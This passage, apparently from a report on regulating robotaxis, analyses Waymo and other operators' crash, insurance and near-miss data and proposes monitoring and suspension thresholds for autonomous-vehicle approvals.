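Insurance claims provide a third measure. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, which covered Waymo's liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have better safety equipment, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

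These figures are close to the 91% for crashes to which the AV mainly contributed, as expected, because people make a liability claim when they hold the other side responsible. If a driver runs a red light and hits a Waymo, the claim will normally go to that driver's insurer. Liability claims are therefore good evidence that an AV doesn't cause crashes, but weak evidence that it avoids crashes other people start.

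### How often another road user broke a rule

Understanding AI's review of 78 Waymo crashes with an injury or an airbag deployment, mentioned earlier, sorts them by what happened:

| What happened | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind | 48 |
| Another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from another direction | 12 |
| Another road user ran into a moving Waymo | 12 |
| Other vehicles crashed without touching the Waymo | 2 |
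| Mixed or unclear responsibility | 4 |

Another road user ran into the Waymo in at least 72 of the 78 crashes, or 92%. If every driver who hits a vehicle from behind has broken a rule, by following too closely or not paying attention, then another road user broke a rule in most of these crashes. The violations that developers usually test account for a much smaller share. Three moving Waymos were hit from the side at an intersection, three were hit by a car turning left across their path, and four were hit by oncoming vehicles that crossed into their lane. Including a cyclist who entered a crosswalk on red, the total is at most 11 of 78, or 14%.

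NHTSA staff found a similar pattern in a larger set of less serious crashes. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) covers 1,493 crashes from all operators between July 2021 and June 2025. Another vehicle struck the AV in 97% of the rear-end crashes and 94% of the same-direction sideswipes. Of the AVs struck from behind with no safety driver on board, 78% had already stopped and 9% were slowing down.

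All these classifications depend at least partly on the operators' descriptions. Jang tested how much this matters by having a language model read the descriptions and decide which vehicle struck the other. Separate data on the damaged areas showed that the AV was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only 7 of them. Human readers may do better, but an assessor should check fault against the damage, video and vehicle data.

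Suppose Teoh and colleagues' readers had missed half of the crashes Waymo contributed to, so that the true number was 20 instead of 10. The reduction in crashes caused by the AV would fall from 91% to about 82%, and the reduction in crashes caused by others would rise from 42% to about 53%. The total would not change, so it is safer to rely on than either part.

### Whether the AV could have avoided the crash

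Even when the other driver was at fault, the AV may not have been safe enough. A Waymo that has been waiting at a red light for ten seconds can do almost nothing to avoid being hit from behind, but in other cases the AV had a choice about where to stop. Four Waymos were hit from behind after stopping to let passengers in or out, and at least one other was hit in a "no stopping" zone in San Francisco.

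In Palo Alto in December 2025, a Waymo turning right stopped inside a crosswalk to yield to a cyclist, who was crossing on red and rode into its side. The crash might still have been avoided if the Waymo had kept moving or stopped earlier. A scooter rider crossing against the light hit a Zoox robotaxi in much the same way. Both vehicles would pass a test that checks only whether the AV yields, so a developer should also record where the AV stops.

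Speed can matter even when the AV is under the limit. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica during drop-off time. It braked from 17 to 6 mph before the impact, and the child had minor injuries. Waymo says a human could not have slowed down as quickly. The street's limit was 25 mph, but a school zone with a 15 mph limit began 40 feet away.

Stopping distance depends on the square of the speed, so the same braking would have stopped a slower vehicle:

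`17² − 6² = 253`, and `√253 ≈ 15.9 mph`

At 15 mph, the Waymo would have stopped before reaching the child if the child had stepped out at the same distance. Its emergency braking may have been better than a human's, but a competent and careful driver might have avoided the crash by approaching more slowly. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating.

Sometimes the AV's own passenger breaks the rules. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* found that 3 of 45 serious crashes happened when a passenger opened a door into another road user's path. The AV can't control what the passenger does, but it can detect an approaching cyclist, warn the passenger and choose a safer place to stop.

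Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues acknowledge in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that people expect an AV to start fewer crashes and to avoid conflicts that others start. For each serious crash, an assessor should therefore ask the developer to replay the last ten seconds with an attentive reference driver in place of the AV, and then with the AV approaching more slowly or stopping elsewhere.

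### What the AV does after a crash

When another road user breaks a traffic law, the worst harm can come after the first impact. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked hard but ended up on top of her. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. A test that ended at the first impact would have recorded a collision caused by the human driver and missed the dragging.

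A Waymo in Scottsdale had the opposite problem in November 2025. A teenager got out while it was moving, and it braked hard and rolled over his foot at 4 mph. It then stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency services lifted it off. Neither "always pull over" nor "never move" is a safe rule after a crash. Violation tests should therefore continue after the impact, with a dummy under or beside the vehicle.

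Cruise stopped its driverless service that October. The company later agreed to a consent order with NHTSA because it had not fully reported the crash. An authority that relies on an operator's reports to judge its fleet has to treat an incomplete report as a safety problem.

### Robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. Waymo's vehicles repeatedly drove past such buses, even after a software update. According to Humanoid Liability, the Austin school district began documenting cases in August 2025, and Waymo recalled its software in December. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October, and the NTSB opened one in January 2026.

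In these cases, only the Waymo broke the law, since the bus had stopped legally. A simulation of lawful traffic could therefore have revealed the fault if it had included a school bus with its stop arm out. Developers who rely on tests that assume lawful traffic should check those tests against the whole local traffic code, including rules that apply only at certain times or to certain vehicles.

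Crash statistics would have revealed the problem very slowly. Suppose a child steps in front of the passing vehicle in 1 of every 10,000 illegal passes. The chance of this happening in twenty illegal passes would be only 0.2%. The fleet's injury rate would look as good as before, even though each vehicle was making the same dangerous mistake.

The school district's role also matters because an AV that doesn't recognize that it has to stop will not log a violation, so the operator may not find the fault in its own data. An authority should collect reports from bus operators, police, emergency services and residents, and compare them with the operator's log.

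When an operator reports that it has installed new software to fix such a fault, the authority should still ask for track tests with a real school bus, approached from both directions and partly hidden by other traffic. Until the AV passes them, the operator can keep it away from bus routes when children are travelling. If the same violation happens again after the fix, the authority has good grounds to suspend service in those conditions, whether or not anyone has been hurt.

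### Other operators

No other operator has published enough data to calculate a comparable crash rate. The table combines figures from Understanding AI and from Teoh and colleagues. Except for Cruise's, the crash counts cover August 2025 to mid-March 2026 and include crashes involving vehicles with safety drivers.

| Operator | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise | 41 driverless crashes that a person might report to the police, in 2022 and 2023; Cruise was or may have been the main contributor in 9 | Matching mileage |
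| Zoox | Five injury crashes | Matching mileage |
| Tesla | No injury crashes, after two in July 2025 | Matching mileage and a description of each crash |
| May Mobility | Two injury crashes, one after a safety driver fell asleep with his hand on the wheel | Matching mileage |
| Apollo Go | Over 118 million driverless miles, announced in February 2026 | Public crash data |

A low crash count like Tesla's proves little without mileage. If Tesla's vehicles had driven 100,000 miles without an injury crash, the 3/n rule would exclude only rates above 30 per million miles, about eight times Waymo's figure for human drivers. The same record over 10 million miles would be impressive. Tesla also redacts the narratives in its reports, so only the company and the regulator can tell what other road users did.

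Apollo Go has enough mileage for a comparison, but the Chinese government does not release crash data. Steven Shladover, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Understanding AI that censors remove public posts about AVs crashing or having problems. An assessor outside China should give no credit for Apollo Go's miles unless the company provides the crash records for those miles.

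Jang compared the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, AVs from operators other than Waymo struck another vehicle 0.14 times as often as they were struck, though the interval runs from 0 to 0.45. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path also made up a smaller share of AV crashes than of human ones. This suggests that other AVs share some of Waymo's pattern, but two fleets could have the same mix of crashes even if one crashed ten times as often.

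### Limits of the comparison with human drivers

The choice of human benchmark can change the result considerably. Waymo's benchmark is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.49. Waymo's is higher mainly because it adds unreported crashes and gives more weight to dense, riskier districts. Teoh and colleagues also left out the Waymo crashes that people would not report, so both comparisons show almost the same reduction, 82% and 81%.

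An assessor can test how robust that agreement is by combining the least favourable figures. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is still 55% below the 1.49 reported by Teoh and colleagues, even though Waymo's figure includes minor injuries that theirs leaves out. The exact size of the reduction is uncertain, but the reduction itself is hard to dismiss.

Operators also choose where their fleets drive. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues describe how one fleet in San Francisco started in areas with a lower human crash rate than the county average. After the commercial launch, it moved into busier areas, where the expected human rate was over 30% above the average. A fixed county benchmark would have made the fleet look too safe compared with human drivers at first, and not safe enough later.

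Empty vehicles also make injury figures look better. About half of the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied had nobody inside, so fewer people could get hurt. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the apparent difference in crash severity between AVs and human drivers. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the vehicle, and that crashes with an airbag deployment have fallen by the same 82%. This is a good answer for the overall result, but an assessor should still use the airbag figures when comparing fleets with different shares of empty trips.

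None of these comparisons shows that an AV meets the legal standard of a competent and careful driver, because the human figures include impaired and distracted drivers. Waymo says it can't calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles people drive attentively. Field data can show that an AV is safer than average traffic, but comparing it with a competent and careful driver requires simulations with a reference driver.

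Finally, a long record is weak evidence of how safe the newest software is. Waymo combines all its software versions in one figure. If a new version had doubled the injury rate during the last 17 million of Waymo's 271 million miles, the overall rate would have risen only from 0.67 to 0.71 per million miles, too little for anyone to notice.

### What US crash reports contain

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state licensing agencies, calls it the only mandatory system of its kind now operating. NHTSA designed it mainly to find defects, so companies have to report crashes but not mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out that researchers can't calculate meaningful crash rates without mileage data, which only Waymo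 volunteers.

Raw counts from the database can be misleading. Companies often filed several reports on the same crash, and Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents. The original rules also covered almost any contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, the impact changed both vehicles' speeds by less than 1 mph.

In June 2025, NHTSA raised the reporting threshold closer to the level at which human drivers report crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues had judged 78% of the earlier crashes too minor for a police report. If companies stopped reporting all of those, their counts would fall by more than three-quarters even if the vehicles drove no differently. An assessor who compares counts from before and after that month should therefore apply the same threshold to both.

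NHTSA has asked for approval to continue the system for three more years, with simpler reports that focus on safety-critical information. Teoh and colleagues want the system to add monthly mileage by location, one main record per crash and a clear distinction between remote assistance and remote driving. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

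A company can also fail to learn about a crash. Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* describes two fatal crashes involving Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one from social media two weeks later and of the other from investigators after a month. Those cars had human drivers, but the same could happen with any AV sold to private owners. The authority should check before approval that the vehicle reports crashes automatically.

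### Monitor encounters and near misses

An assessor can't tell from crashes alone how well an AV handles other drivers' violations, because the crash record doesn't include the violations it handled safely. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions in 271 million miles. If it had to respond to a red-light runner every 3,750 miles, the illustrative figure from earlier, it encountered about 72,000 of them. Even if all 15 crashes involved red-light runners, only 1 in 4,800 encounters led to an injury crash. If encounters were ten times rarer, the same 15 crashes would mean 1 in 480.

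An operator should therefore log every violation encounter, including those that end harmlessly. Each entry should contain:

- what the other road user did, with speed, position and signal colour;
- when the AV could first have detected the problem and when it responded;
- the smallest gap and the hardest braking;
- any traffic rule the AV broke;
- the software version and the place.

The safety case should state in advance how many encounters and near misses to expect. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles in its first month. The developer assumed one violation encounter per 10,000 miles, a near miss in 1 of every 50 encounters and a crash in 1 of every 1,000. It defined a near miss as two road users passing the same point less than half a second apart.

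| First month | Expected | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Violation encounters | 100 | 150 |
| Near misses | 2 | 9 |
| Crashes | 0.1 | 0 |

The AV would probably have had no crashes even if it were several times more dangerous than expected, so the zero crash count is weak evidence of safety. The other two rows are more worrying. People break the rules 50% more often than the developer assumed, perhaps because they behave differently around AVs. That alone would raise the expected number of near misses from two to three, but nine were recorded. The chance of nine or more when three are expected is only about 0.4%, so the AV is probably also worse at handling violations than the tests predicted.

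An AV can't record a violation it doesn't detect, which is a serious weakness in the log. An assessor can check for this with roadside cameras. If the cameras show 50 red-light runners close to the operator's vehicles and the log contains 40, the log is missing one in five, and the missing ones are likely to be the most dangerous. The operator should also run stored sensor data through different detection software, because the original software would tend to miss the same cars again.

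Near misses are especially useful after a software update. If an operator installs a new version in a tenth of a fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, that version covers 400,000 miles a week. At Waymo's injury rate, a version as safe as the old one would take about 37 weeks to have ten injury crashes. A worse version could injure many people in that time, while a rise in near misses might be clear within days.

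### Agree when to restrict or withdraw the approval

The authority and the developer should agree on thresholds before launch, when neither knows which side the thresholds will favour. The authority should not wait for statistical proof that a fleet is too dangerous. If the limit is one injury crash per million miles and the fleet's true rate is twice that, the authority would typically see nine injury crashes in 4.5 million miles before it could say with 95% confidence that the fleet exceeds the limit.

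Earlier signs should therefore lead to smaller, reversible steps:

| What the monitoring finds | What the authority should do |
|---|---|
| More violation encounters than the safety case assumed | Have the developer recalculate the crash rate, and stop the fleet from growing until it is acceptable |
| More near misses per encounter than the tests predicted | Return to the previous software version if it did better, or keep AVs away from the places concerned |
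| The AV repeatedly breaks the same safety rule | Exclude the conditions in which it happens until the fix passes independent tests |
| The same violation after a fix | Suspend driverless service in those conditions |
| A serious crash that an attentive driver would have avoided | Suspend the affected function until the developer finds the cause and checks the rest of the fleet |
| A crash rate clearly above the approved limit | Withdraw the approval |
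| Missing or misleading reports | Suspend driverless service until an independent auditor has checked the data |

The thresholds also have to allow for chance. If the limit is one crash per million miles, a fleet that just meets it has about a 5% chance of five or more crashes in its first 2 million miles. Withdrawing approval at five crashes would therefore punish some acceptable fleets. Pausing expansion at that point costs the operator much less and gives the authority time to examine each crash.

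A suspended fleet should return in stages, starting with the scenario that exposed the fault. The developer then repeats the lawful and violation tests and updates the assumed encounter rates with road data. Miles driven by the faulty version can still help estimate those rates, because they show what other people did, but they shouldn't count as evidence that the corrected version responds well.
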